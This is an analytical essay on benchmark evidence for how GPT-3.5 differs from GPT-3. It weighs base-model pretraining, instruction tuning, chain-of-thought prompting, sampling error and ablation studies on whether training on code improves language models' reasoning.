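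The HELM researchers took text-davinci-002's success as evidence that instruction tuning has broad benefits. They also pointed to an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic that ranked third in accuracy with only 52 billion parameters. This is reasonable evidence that tuning helps, but it doesn't show how much tuning helped text-davinci-002, which was also built on a better base model than davinci. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the base model, the researchers needed scores for code-davinci-002 on the same questions.

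HELM apparently never collected scores for code-davinci-002 on MMLU and the other question-answering tests. The scores it reports for that model come from tests of reasoning, programming and law, and from a test of whether models reproduce licensed code. HELM ran 57,051 queries on code-davinci-002, compared with 599,815 on text-davinci-002. The MMLU ranking also suggests that code-davinci-002 was left out, because the Anthropic model is listed second with 49.8%, while other researchers measured code-davinci-002 at 64.5% and 69.1%. If the ranking had included code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 would probably not have led on MMLU, and perhaps not on some of the other question-answering tests either.

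Two of the scores from the tests that code-davinci-002 did take are hard to believe. It got 0% on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and 0% on a second legal test. Random guessing would score about 20% on the LSAT questions, so a zero suggests a problem with the answer format or the test itself, rather than an inability to reason about law.

Later versions of HELM did not add code-davinci-002. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), released nine months after OpenAI first shut that model down, covered text-davinci-002 again and added text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The project is winding down, with maintenance mode starting on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The researchers published all the prompts and outputs from the original test, so others can still check how they arrived at a score.

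### MMLU

Two other groups compared code-davinci-002 with the models tuned from it on MMLU, a set of about 15,000 high-school and college-level questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) collected scores for 19 models. Its lead author, Yao Fu, had also written the first analysis of GPT-3.5's abilities. The group ran its own tests of gpt-3.5-turbo but took the scores for code-davinci-002 and the text-davinci models from earlier papers, including the 2022 Flan-PaLM paper by Chung and colleagues. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran its own tests of all the OpenAI models with the same settings, partly because OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw the older ones.

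| Model | Last known stage of training | Fu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining | No score | 34.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | No score | 46.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Tuning for chat | 67.3 | 66.6 |

Code-davinci-002 scored almost 35 points higher than davinci, the other base model, and no later stage of training changed the score nearly as much. GPT-3.5 therefore had most of its advantage over GPT-3 on this exam before OpenAI tuned the model.

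Some of that advantage may be spurious. MMLU came out in 2020, after the end of davinci's training data but before the end of code-davinci-002's, so only the newer model could have seen the published test during pretraining. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. HELM could not check most of its models for this either, and warned that it did not know how far such exposure had compromised its results.

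Scores fell after FeedME in both columns, by 4.5 points in one and 7.0 in the other. In the first column, text-davinci-003 is level with the base model again, which would suggest that the last stage of training reversed the loss, but in the second it is still more than 5 points behind.

FeedME had the opposite effect on the older base model, since text-davinci-001 scored 12 points higher than davinci. This might be because davinci had trouble giving an answer in the right form. Zheng and colleagues had each model write its answer freely and then looked for the letter of the chosen option, so a model that could identify the right option but did not write its letter got no credit. They acknowledged that this puts base models at a disadvantage and included solved examples in the prompts to reduce it. The disadvantage makes code-davinci-002's result more convincing, because this base model still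 beat all the tuned models in the table.

The loss from FeedME extended beyond MMLU. The same researchers used ten tests of knowledge and commonsense reasoning, and text-davinci-002 scored lower than code-davinci-002 on eight. The biggest drop was on LAMBADA, from 84.9% to 66.0%. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which is very close to what a model does in pretraining, so the base model's high score is unsurprising. The biggest gain was on HellaSwag, from 56.4% to 64.9%.

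### Language tasks with and without examples

All the comparisons so far gave the models solved examples. In a March 2023 study, Ye and colleagues tested them with no examples, one example or three. Testing without examples is closer to how most people use a chatbot. The study covers nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets in English and Chinese, and tried three differently worded prompts each time.

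The table compares the base model with the two text-davinci models that followed it. Each figure is an average over the three prompts. The figures for reading comprehension and finding names are F1 scores, which penalize both omissions and wrong inclusions. The rest are accuracy in percent.

| Task | No examples: code-davinci-002 | No examples: text-davinci-002 | No examples: text-davinci-003 | Three examples: code-davinci-002 | Three examples: text-davinci-002 | Three examples: text-davinci-003 |
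|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in laptop reviews | 92.9 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 78.9 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| Parts of speech (WSJ) | 46.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Finding names (ACE 2005) | 25.1 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 35.7 | 54.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 56.7 | 47.4 | 67.2 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
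| Sentences with the same meaning (MRPC) | 70.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 50.7 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

Without examples, text-davinci-002 beat its base model on five of the eight tasks. With three examples, it was ahead on only two. The base model improved on every task when given examples, sometimes greatly. Its score for finding names rose from 25 to 67, while text-davinci-002's stayed at about 35.

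A large part of what FeedME added on these tasks was the ability to work out what the user wanted. The base model could get much of the same information from three examples. On duplicate questions, text-davinci-002 led by 25 points when the models had only an instruction, but by about 1 point when they also had examples. On laptop reviews and reading comprehension, the base model was better even without examples. The pronoun task was the only one in the table where text-davinci-002 kept a lead of several points with three examples.

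Adding examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. On a different set of names, taken from news reports, code-davinci-002 scored 69 without examples, 73 with one and 55 with three. Most models did worse at classifying film reviews when the prompt contained examples. Ye and colleagues suspected that the prompts had become too long, since each example was a whole review.

They concluded that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and worse on matching sentences by meaning. Their figures only partly support this. Text-davinci-003 was slightly worse on MRPC, but without examples it was 18 points better at identifying duplicate questions and 20 points better on SNLI. These gains largely disappeared when the models were given three examples, so RLHF, or whatever else changed between the two models, may also have helped mainly with understanding instructions.

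The study also tested davinci with three examples, so the two base models can be compared. Code-davinci-002 was far better on some tasks, scoring 75% against davinci's 35% on SNLI and 86% against 47% on parts of speech. On opinions in restaurant reviews, davinci scored 99% and code-davinci-002 scored 98%. The new pretraining therefore made little difference to an easy task that davinci could already do with examples.

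Ye and colleagues also altered the test questions to measure the models' robustness. In one version of the reading test, they added a distracting sentence to the passage. With three examples, code-davinci-002 fell from 92.9 to 61.4 and text-davinci-003 from 88.9 to 67.1, so the base model lost its lead. The researchers found no general improvement in robustness from one model to the next.

### Sampling error

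Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 questions from each dataset because OpenAI limited how quickly researchers could send queries. They tested text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000. They wrote that the small samples did not affect the overall trends, which is probably true of the large differences but not of the small ones.

Suppose a model gets 93 out of 100 questions right, as code-davinci-002 did on restaurant reviews without examples. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n questions is

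1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/100) ≈ 0.05.

The margin is 5 percentage points either way, so the model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be from 88% to 98%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for scores near 100%, gives about 86% to 97%. With 1,000 questions the margin would be 1.6 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.5.

Text-davinci-002 scored 91.3% on the same reviews, 1.7 points below the base model. The margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 5.6 points, larger than for either score alone. The gap is therefore too small to show that the base model was better.

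By the same calculation, code-davinci-002's leads of almost 12 points on laptop reviews and on MRPC, both with three examples, are too large to put down to chance. So is text-davinci-002's lead on duplicate questions without examples. But the base model's 9-point lead on SNLI without examples and text-davinci-002's 5-point lead on pronouns with three examples are both within the margin of about 10 points. It is therefore uncertain whether tuning gave a lasting advantage even on pronouns, the one task where it seemed to.

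Ye and colleagues report each score with a ± figure, such as "92.88±2.14", which shows how much the score varied between the three prompts. It doesn't include sampling error. On one set of restaurant reviews, code-davinci-002 scored 100% with all three prompts, so the figure was 0.00, but with 100 questions its true accuracy could still have been as low as about 97%.

HELM used larger samples. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so code-davinci-002's 17-point lead over text-davinci-002 on GSM8K is well outside it. Text-davinci-002's leads on HellaSwag and the factual questions were only 0.4 points, so its lead in all nine question-answering scenarios was partly luck. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* says that, with 1,000 questions and three sets of examples, some of its claims may not be statistically significant.

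### Prompts and answer formats

A larger sample does not reduce errors that come from the prompt. Ye and colleagues report two sets of results on SQuAD 1.1, another reading test, with no examples in the prompt, and the two sets rank the models in opposite orders. In an overview with a single score for each model, text-davinci-002 beats code-davinci-002 by 89.0 to 83.4. In the averages over three prompts, it loses by 78.6 to 83.6, because its score varied by about 11 points from prompt to prompt, while the base model's varied by less than 3. The researchers chose these three prompts from a larger collection because they performed best, so the scores are probably higher than an ordinary user would have got.

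The choice of examples can matter just as much. In HELM, most models' scores changed by less than 3 points when the researchers switched to another set of five examples, but davinci was one of the exceptions. It scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 with three different sets on questions about a given passage.

Prompts also explain why the same model can have two very different scores on the same test. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002, the base model, scored 52.1% in HELM and 66.6% in the results that Fu and colleagues collected in 2023, while text-davinci-002 scored 35.0% and 55.4%. The collected results used chain-of-thought prompts, while HELM mostly prompted models for the answer alone. The base model led by 17 points in HELM and 11 in the collected results, so the apparent loss from tuning depends on the prompt.

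Another problem is that researchers cannot always read a model's output as an answer. Ye and colleagues counted unreadable output as wrong, which hurt davinci most. On the restaurant reviews, only 13% of its responses were readable without examples, and it scored 10%. With three examples, all its responses were readable, and it scored 99%. Davinci could already judge the reviews without examples, so the 10% score is a very poor measure of that ability. On SNLI, the share of readable responses rose from 86% without examples to 100% with three, but davinci's score rose only from 31% to 35%, about what it would have got by guessing among the three possible answers.

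Most of the prompts ended with "Answer:". When the researchers removed that word, the share of readable responses from davinci fell from 100% to zero on MRPC, but the change made no difference on film reviews.

Tuned models had trouble with formats too. Without examples, text-davinci-001 and gpt-3.5-turbo could not label parts of speech in the required form on the WSJ data, so they have no score there. On SQuAD 1.1, gpt-3.5-turbo tended to reply in full sentences when the expected answer was a word or phrase. Without examples, only about 27% of its answers matched the expected text exactly, though many of the others contained the right answer. With three examples, its answers were shorter and more than 60% matched. Code-davinci-002's three-example exact-match scores on SQuAD 1.1 are unusable because they are identical to its F1 scores to two decimal places, apparently through a copying error.

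Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems but create another. There are at least three ways to put such a question to a language model:

- The researcher shows the model each option separately and takes the one to which it assigns the highest probability.
- The researcher does the same, but corrects for how probable each option would be without the question.
- The researcher shows all the options together, as in a school exam, and asks for a letter.

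The HELM researchers tried all three methods on HellaSwag with Meta's OPT, which scored 79.1% with the first, 54.8% with the second and 30.2% with the third. The first score would have made OPT one of the most accurate models in HELM, while the last was barely better than guessing. All six models in this experiment did best with the first method and worst with the third, which makes sense because HellaSwag is about continuing a text.

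On other tests, the method that gave the highest score depended on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of commonsense questions, OPT scored 58.6% with the second method and 30.9% in the exam format, while Anthropic's instruction-tuned model scored 55.8% and 69.6%. OPT was therefore about 3 points ahead with the second method but almost 39 points behind in the exam format. Of the six models, only Anthropic's got its best scores on OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU in the exam format. If its tuning was the reason, a test in that format will exaggerate how much tuning adds to a model's knowledge or reasoning.

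This makes it more striking that code-davinci-002, which had no disclosed tuning, beat text-davinci-002 on MMLU when it had to answer with a letter. It might have scored higher with another method of answering. The HELM researchers left OpenAI's models out of the experiment to save money, so there is no measurement of how much the exam format affected code-davinci-002's score.

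## Did training on code give GPT-3.5 its step-by-step reasoning?

Fu and colleagues suspected that training on code gave GPT-3.5 its step-by-step reasoning, largely because they believed that the original GPT-3 (davinci) could not reason this way. Scores published in 2022 contradict this belief. Davinci solved 44% of a set of arithmetic problems when the prompt included worked solutions, compared with 8% when it had to answer directly. GPT-3.5 did much better, so code may have strengthened the ability. But GPT-3 already had some of it after training on very little code.

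### How a chain-of-thought helps

Most of these comparisons use GSM8K. Here is a problem in its style: A school buys 6 boxes of paper with 5 packs in each, and the teachers use 4 packs a day. How many packs are left after 5 days?

A model that answers directly must do two multiplications and a subtraction in the computation for a single token, "10". It might subtract only one day's use and write "26" instead. A chain-of-thought answer would be: "6 boxes of 5 packs make 30 packs. In 5 days the teachers use 5 × 4 = 20 packs. 30 − 20 = 10, so 10 packs are left." When the model reaches the final number, 30 and 20 are already in the text, so it only has to do one subtraction.

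In symbols, a model that answers question q directly needs a high value of p(a | q) for the right answer a. With two intermediate steps, s₁ and s₂, it makes three predictions instead:

p(s₁ | q) × p(s₂ | q, s₁) × p(a | q, s₁, s₂).

Each of these is easier than the direct prediction, although a mistake in an early step usually spoils the answer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced this way of prompting in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes each example in such a prompt as having an input, reasoning and an output. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked solutions by hand and used the same eight for six sets of arithmetic problems.

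They also found that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, got 83% of calculations right when there was one operation, 36% with two and 9.5% with three. Working in steps therefore helps a great deal, because it splits a calculation into single operations.

PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, scored 17.9% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 56.5% when it used a chain of thought. Simpler explanations did not account for this gain. The model scored 17.7% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it the extra computation without the content, and 18.0% when it gave its reasoning after the answer.

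In another of these tests, PaLM wrote only an equation before its answer and scored 21.7%, less than 4 points above direct answering. The equation is the part of a solution that looks most like code. But PaLM apparently struggled mainly with turning the word problem into an equation, and it's less obvious how training on programs would teach that.

### Scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could reason step by step without worked solutions in the prompt. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. Then they gave the model the question and the reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number it wrote next as its answer.

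They ran this test and the few-shot version on three of OpenAI's largest models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems that each take several operations.

| Model | No examples, direct | No examples, "step by step" | Eight examples, direct | Eight examples, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
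| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

Davinci's score rose more than fivefold with a chain of thought, both with and without examples. Its 19% without examples may be too low, because Kojima and colleagues compared prompt wordings only on text-davinci-002, and a different sentence might have suited davinci better. On text-davinci-002, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, about 21 points less than the full sentence, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%.

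With eight worked solutions, text-davinci-001 did worse than davinci, the model OpenAI tuned to make it. The gap is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5, so tuning probably damaged the model's ability to learn from worked solutions. This weakens the essay's comparison with code-cushman-001, because tuning, rather than a lack of code, would explain part of text-davinci-001's weakness. Without examples, text-davinci-001 did far better than davinci.

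Text-davinci-002 did much better than both, but its lead doesn't isolate the effect of code, because OpenAI had changed the base model and the tuning data together. Kojima and colleagues did not test code-davinci-002, which would have helped separate the effects of these changes. In a footnote, they said that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differed in their tuning data, which ran to October 2019 for 001 and June 2021 for 002. They also listed the lack of public information about training data as a limitation.

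Wei and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, but not in the first version of their paper, which Wei posted on 28 January 2022, before OpenAI released the model. Wei posted the sixth version on 10 January 2023. An early version compares davinci with LaMDA on GSM8K and MultiArith and finds them about equally good. Using a chain of thought raised LaMDA's scores from 6% to 15% on GSM8K and from 8% to 45% on MultiArith. The MultiArith result is very close to what Kojima and colleagues found for davinci.

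The final version gives these GSM8K scores for newer models:

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Wei and colleagues label text-davinci-002 "GPT-3 175B" in this table, but that model was not built on the 2020 GPT-3. Anyone who took the label literally would credit the 2020 model with a score of 46.9%, although it scored about the same as LaMDA in the early version of the paper.

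These scores nearly rule out FeedME as the source of GPT-3.5's reasoning. Code-davinci-002, the base model, scored 16 percentage points higher than the model tuned from it with FeedME. HELM found a similar gap. HELM's GSM8K prompts probably contained worked solutions, though most of its other prompts did not, because code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% there, far above the 19.7% it scored here when answering directly.

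The remaining difference is in pretraining, and PaLM fits the code hypothesis poorly. Only about 5% of its training data was code, yet it came within about 6 points of code-davinci-002 on GSM8K. PaLM scored slightly higher on two easier sets of word problems, SVAMP (79.0% to 76.4%) and MAWPS (93.3% to 92.6%), but clearly lower on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions (35.8% to 45.3%). Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that PaLM still saw a lot of code, about 39 billion of the 780 billion tokens Google trained it on.

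### Code models on structured language tasks

If what a model learns from code carries over to ordinary language, models trained on code should do better on tasks that contain no programming. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested this on tasks in which a model reads a text and produces a graph. For example, a model might have to work out that, when someone makes tea, boiling the water and finding a cup can happen in either order but must both come before pouring.

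A language model can only write text, so researchers usually have it write the graph as a flat list of points and connections. Madaan and colleagues argued that such lists look very unlike the text that models read in pretraining, so they asked the model to write the graph as program code instead. On three such tasks, Codex with code-style prompts did better than GPT-3 with a few examples. It also did better than T5, a smaller Google model that they had tuned for the task.

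This is good evidence that code training helps a model produce structured answers. It is weaker evidence that code training improves reasoning, because the researchers attribute the advantage mainly to the output format. A model trained on a lot of code is better at writing in a code-like format, but it may be no better than GPT-3 at working out how to make tea. The Codex and GPT-3 models also differed in more than how much code they were trained on.

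The advantage does not seem to extend far beyond such tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, tried code-style prompts on a wider range of language tasks and found that they seldom helped. If code training had improved the models' language reasoning in general, and code-style prompts were needed to bring this out, the prompts should have helped more often. But a model could also learn reasoning from code and apply it well in plain English, so this result is stronger evidence against the value of code-style prompts than against the value of code training.

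### What the proposed mechanisms predict

There are several ideas about how code could improve reasoning, and they predict different results.

The most popular explanation is that models learn to work in steps by training on programs. A program for the paper problem would compute the number of packs bought and the number used, then subtract one from the other. Wei and colleagues suggested that one could view chains of thought as "natural language programs", and cited earlier work in which models carried out Python programs by writing down the intermediate values.

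If this is how code helps, it should mainly improve answers in which the model writes out its steps. With eight examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 beat davinci on MultiArith by 49 points when both wrote a chain-of-thought, and by 26 points when both answered directly. The larger gain with chain-of-thought fits this explanation, but a better habit of writing steps can't explain why direct answers also improved, from 8% to 34%. Something else had improved as well, perhaps the model's arithmetic or its understanding of the questions.

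Peter Liu suggested that code teaches a model to use distant parts of its input. If so, the gains should be biggest on long texts. But text-davinci-002 beat davinci by 60 points on MultiArith, where problems average only 32 words, with no examples in the prompt. Without examples, a problem and its solution usually fit in a short paragraph. FeedME contributed to that lead, since tuning helps most when there are no examples, but better use of distant text is unlikely to be the main reason for an improvement on such short problems.

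A third idea is that code teaches a model to keep track of changing values. Predicting the next line of a program often depends on what a variable currently contains. Kojima and colleagues ran two tests on text-davinci-002 that measure something similar. In one, people flip a coin or leave it alone four times, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up. In the other, people swap three objects several times, and the model has to work out who ends up with which.

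Text-davinci-002 did about as well as guessing on both tasks when it answered directly. It scored at most 54% on the coin task, where guessing gives 50%, and 31% on the objects task, where guessing gives about 33%. With "Let's think step by step", it scored 91% and 52%. If code had taught the model to track values internally, the direct scores should have been higher. Code may still have helped it track values it had written down, but the study reports no davinci scores on these two tasks, so we can't tell how much of this ability was new.

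The kinds of mistake a model makes would be a more precise test. Wei and colleagues sorted 50 of LaMDA's wrong GSM8K answers by what it would take to correct them:

- 8% contained only an error of arithmetic.
- 16% put a wrong number into otherwise correct reasoning. In one, a coach worked 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at $30 an hour, and LaMDA multiplied 15 by 30 to get the number of hours.
- 22% left out a single step.
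- 54% had larger problems, mostly a misunderstanding of the question.

If GPT-3.5 learned from code to track values, it should make fewer mistakes like the one about the coach, and if it learned to work in steps, it should leave out fewer steps. Neither skill should help much with understanding the question, which was LaMDA's most common problem. The same analysis of davinci and code-davinci-002 would have shown which kinds of mistake the new pretraining reduced, which accuracy scores alone can't show.

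### Scale and training loss

Model size is the main rival explanation for chain-of-thought reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step improved on direct answers only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than when they answered directly.

The same happened within the GPT-3 family, where the training data contained little code. Kojima and colleagues reported that, with eight worked solutions in the prompt, the GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored between 2% and 6% on MultiArith, while davinci scored 44%. PaLM gives an even clearer comparison, because Google trained its three sizes on the same mixture of text and code. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score by 0.3 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 3.5 for 62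 billion and 30.5 for 540 billion. The proportion of code therefore can't explain why only the largest model gained so much.

Training on code was also not enough by itself to give small models step-by-step reasoning. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had trained on data that included code from GitHub. It scored 2.7% on MultiArith when it answered directly and 2.5% when prompted with "Let's think step by step".

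LaMDA, the other model with a clear gain, is a weaker counterexample than davinci because about an eighth of its training data came from programming sites, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums. Davinci's training data probably also included some code from web pages. None of the models that reason step by step in these comparisons is known to have been trained without code.

The best remaining evidence for code is Fu and colleagues' report that code-cushman-001 could reason step by step with only 12 billion parameters. UL2, with 20 billion, gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K from reasoning this way. If the report is right, code may have let a smaller model reason step by step, which is a weaker claim than that code created the ability. This would also fit the PaLM results, in which size mattered a great deal among models with the same share of code.

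Outsiders don't know code-davinci-002's size or how long it was trained, so they can't separate the effect of training on code from the effect of scale. Later research suggests that size may not be the right quantity to compare. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) relates abilities to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did better than guessing only once their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of these tasks. The pattern remained with metrics that give partial credit.

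By this account, OpenAI could have brought a model past the threshold by making it larger, training it for longer or improving its data. OpenAI released code-davinci-002 almost two years after GPT-3 and had learned a lot about training in the meantime, so the newer model's loss on ordinary text was very likely lower. But OpenAI didn't publish the figures, and losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data.

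### Worked solutions in the training data

A model could also learn to reason in steps from the many worked solutions written in ordinary prose in textbooks, homework forums and tutorials. GPT-3's training text must have included some of these. GPT-3.5's training text was newer and there may have been more of it, so it could have included many more.

Code data also contains a lot of step-by-step English. Programmers write comments that explain what each part of a program does and why, and programming sites publish explanations alongside their code. So even if training on this data did improve GPT-3.5's reasoning, the improvement could have come from the English rather than the code.

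Wei and colleagues provide some evidence of how much training on worked solutions can help. GSM8K includes 7,473 training problems with step-by-step solutions. When the researchers tuned LaMDA on all of them, it solved 31.0% of the test problems, compared with 19.5% when it had only eight worked solutions in its prompt. Both versions used an external calculator. A few thousand solutions, with no added programs, raised the score by more than half. Tuning on a single kind of problem is narrower than pretraining, and the improvement may not have carried over to other tasks. But a fairly small amount of the right text could have visibly raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, the benchmark people most often cited as evidence of its reasoning.

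OpenAI's researchers created GSM8K in 2021, so the company had these solutions before it released code-davinci-002. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had included part of the GSM8K training set in that model's pretraining data. It has not said whether it did the same for GPT-3.5.

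## What happens when models are pretrained with and without code?

To measure directly what code contributes, researchers would train two models of the same size and architecture for the same amount, and give code to only one. OpenAI's released models don't allow this comparison because davinci and code-davinci-002 differ in so many ways. Open models seldom allow it either. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama had more training as well as more code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that most such pairs differ in both respects.

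Since 2023, several groups have trained their own models with and without code. These experiments, called ablations, remove one part of training and measure what changes. The models are far smaller than GPT-3, and the results disagree, partly because the groups define "code" differently.

### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 100 billion tokens of text and wants to try a version with 25% code. To keep the amount of computation the same, the developer trains the new model on 75 billion tokens of text and 25 billion of code. If the new model scores lower on some test, the code may have done harm, or the text it replaced may have been more useful for that test.

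The developer could instead keep all the text and add code on top. For code to make up a share m of the total, the model has to train on

N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

tokens, or about 133 billion in this example. The model now loses no text, but it gets a third more training, which usually helps whatever the data is. A second model trained on 133 billion tokens of text alone would show how much of any gain came from the extra training.

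Comparing models that get the same total amount of training, with and without code, shows whether code is a better use of that training than more text, which matters to a developer with limited money. Adding code to a fixed amount of text shows whether the model gains anything from code at all. Fu and colleagues' hypothesis about GPT-3.5 is closer to the second question, since they suggested that code was the source of an ability. That could be true even if the same amount of extra mathematical text would have worked better.

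### Early results from small models

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each. One was PanGu, an existing Chinese model trained on 100 GB of text. They trained the other on a similar 100 GB of text plus 50 GB of Python. The table gives an F1 score for reading comprehension and accuracy in percent for everything else.

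| Test | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic exam | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Reading comprehension (DuReader) | 15.3 | 8.7 |

The scores Ma and colleagues report only weakly support their conclusion that code significantly improves general reasoning with almost no harm to other tasks. Every score for the logic exam is a multiple of 1/22, so the exam apparently had 22 questions, and the model with code got one more right. The scores for analogies fit a test of 335 questions, and the 4-point gap is within that test's margin of error of about 7 points. The loss in reading comprehension is larger than any of the gains.

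The two models differed in more than code. Petty and colleagues worked out that PanGu had trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and the new model on about 42 billion, almost 60% more. No text-only model had the extra training. The new model also used a larger vocabulary, of 130,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought, which raised the score on analogies from 32.2% to 69.6% for the text-only model and from 36.1% to 72.8% for the model with code, so the gap between them hardly changed. However, they supplied the reasoning for each question in the prompt, so they measured how well a model uses an explanation. The claim about GPT-3.5 is that code helped it write one.

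Adding code at the instruction-tuning stage had even less effect on reasoning. PanGu got one more logic question right and did slightly better on law, but it did worse on science and analogies.

Petty and colleagues controlled for the amount of training, though with much smaller models of 374 million parameters. They mixed web text with code from GitHub and trained five models on each mixture from different random starting points. In one set of runs, they fixed the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0 to 90%. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code, up to half of the total. They also trained text-only models on the same totals for comparison.

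Code helped when the answer had a formal structure. In one task, the model has to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula that identifies who ate and what they ate. The difficult questions put familiar phrases in positions absent from the examples the model was tuned on. On the simpler version of this task, a line fitted to the scores on these questions rises by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code when code replaces text within a fixed budget. The line is slightly steeper when code is added to the text.

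The models trained on more code were better at giving each word its correct role, which suggests that they learned something from code about how parts combine. The researchers also checked whether better bracket-closing could explain the results, but more code generally made no difference to how often the brackets balanced.

Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. With a fixed training budget, the benefit was greatest when code made up 40% to 50% of the data, and it shrank at higher shares.

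The models got worse at rewriting active sentences in the passive, working out what a speaker implies, recognising the shared meaning of related words, and answering general knowledge questions. This happened even when code was added without removing any text, so a loss of text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller proportion of natural language weakens what a model learns about how language works.

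They also fitted a line for each of the non-programming tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tests. More code made the results more uneven and increased the gains on the tasks that benefited most. In the analysis they report in most detail, the change in the average was not statistically significant, so it does not support their statement that code is "on balance helpful".

### Code first, then text

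Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code. Compared with text alone, 25% code raised the average language reasoning score by 3.4% and lowered the world knowledge score by 3.4%, in relative terms rather than percentage points. With 75% code, reasoning was still about as good, but world knowledge was 31% worse. A model trained on code alone did badly at both.

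The order of training had a larger effect than the share of code. The researchers trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It did 8.8% better on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, although it had less than half as much text. A model trained on equal parts of code and text throughout did only 3.2% better than the text-only model. World knowledge was again worse with code. Judging from the gaps the researchers report, the model that began with code alone did about 14% worse on it than the text-only model.

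Pretraining on an equal mixture of code and text, and then on mostly text, was a better compromise. It improved reasoning by 8.2% and world knowledge by about 4%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

This is the best evidence from a fixed budget that code can improve performance outside programming. But the "reasoning" tests cover tasks such as answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible ending and working out what a pronoun refers to. None of these is much like the multi-step mathematics on which GPT-3.5 improved so much, so a model could improve at choosing endings without improving on GSM8K, or the reverse.

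Aryabumi and colleagues also compared kinds of code in models trained only on code. Replacing 15% of the code with Jupyter notebooks (which combine programs with explanations), StackExchange threads and GitHub discussions improved language reasoning by 6.3%. Replacing 20% with markup, such as web pages and formatted documents, improved it by 2.8%. These materials contain a lot of ordinary English, which the models otherwise had little of, so it isn't surprising that they helped with language.

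Replacing 10% of the code with programs that the company had generated and formally verified gave the largest improvement, 9%. Viraat Aryabumi told VentureBeat that the company had created Python solutions to a set of problem statements. The result is evidence that good code helps on its own, unless the data included the problem statements, which would make it partly a mixture of English and code too.

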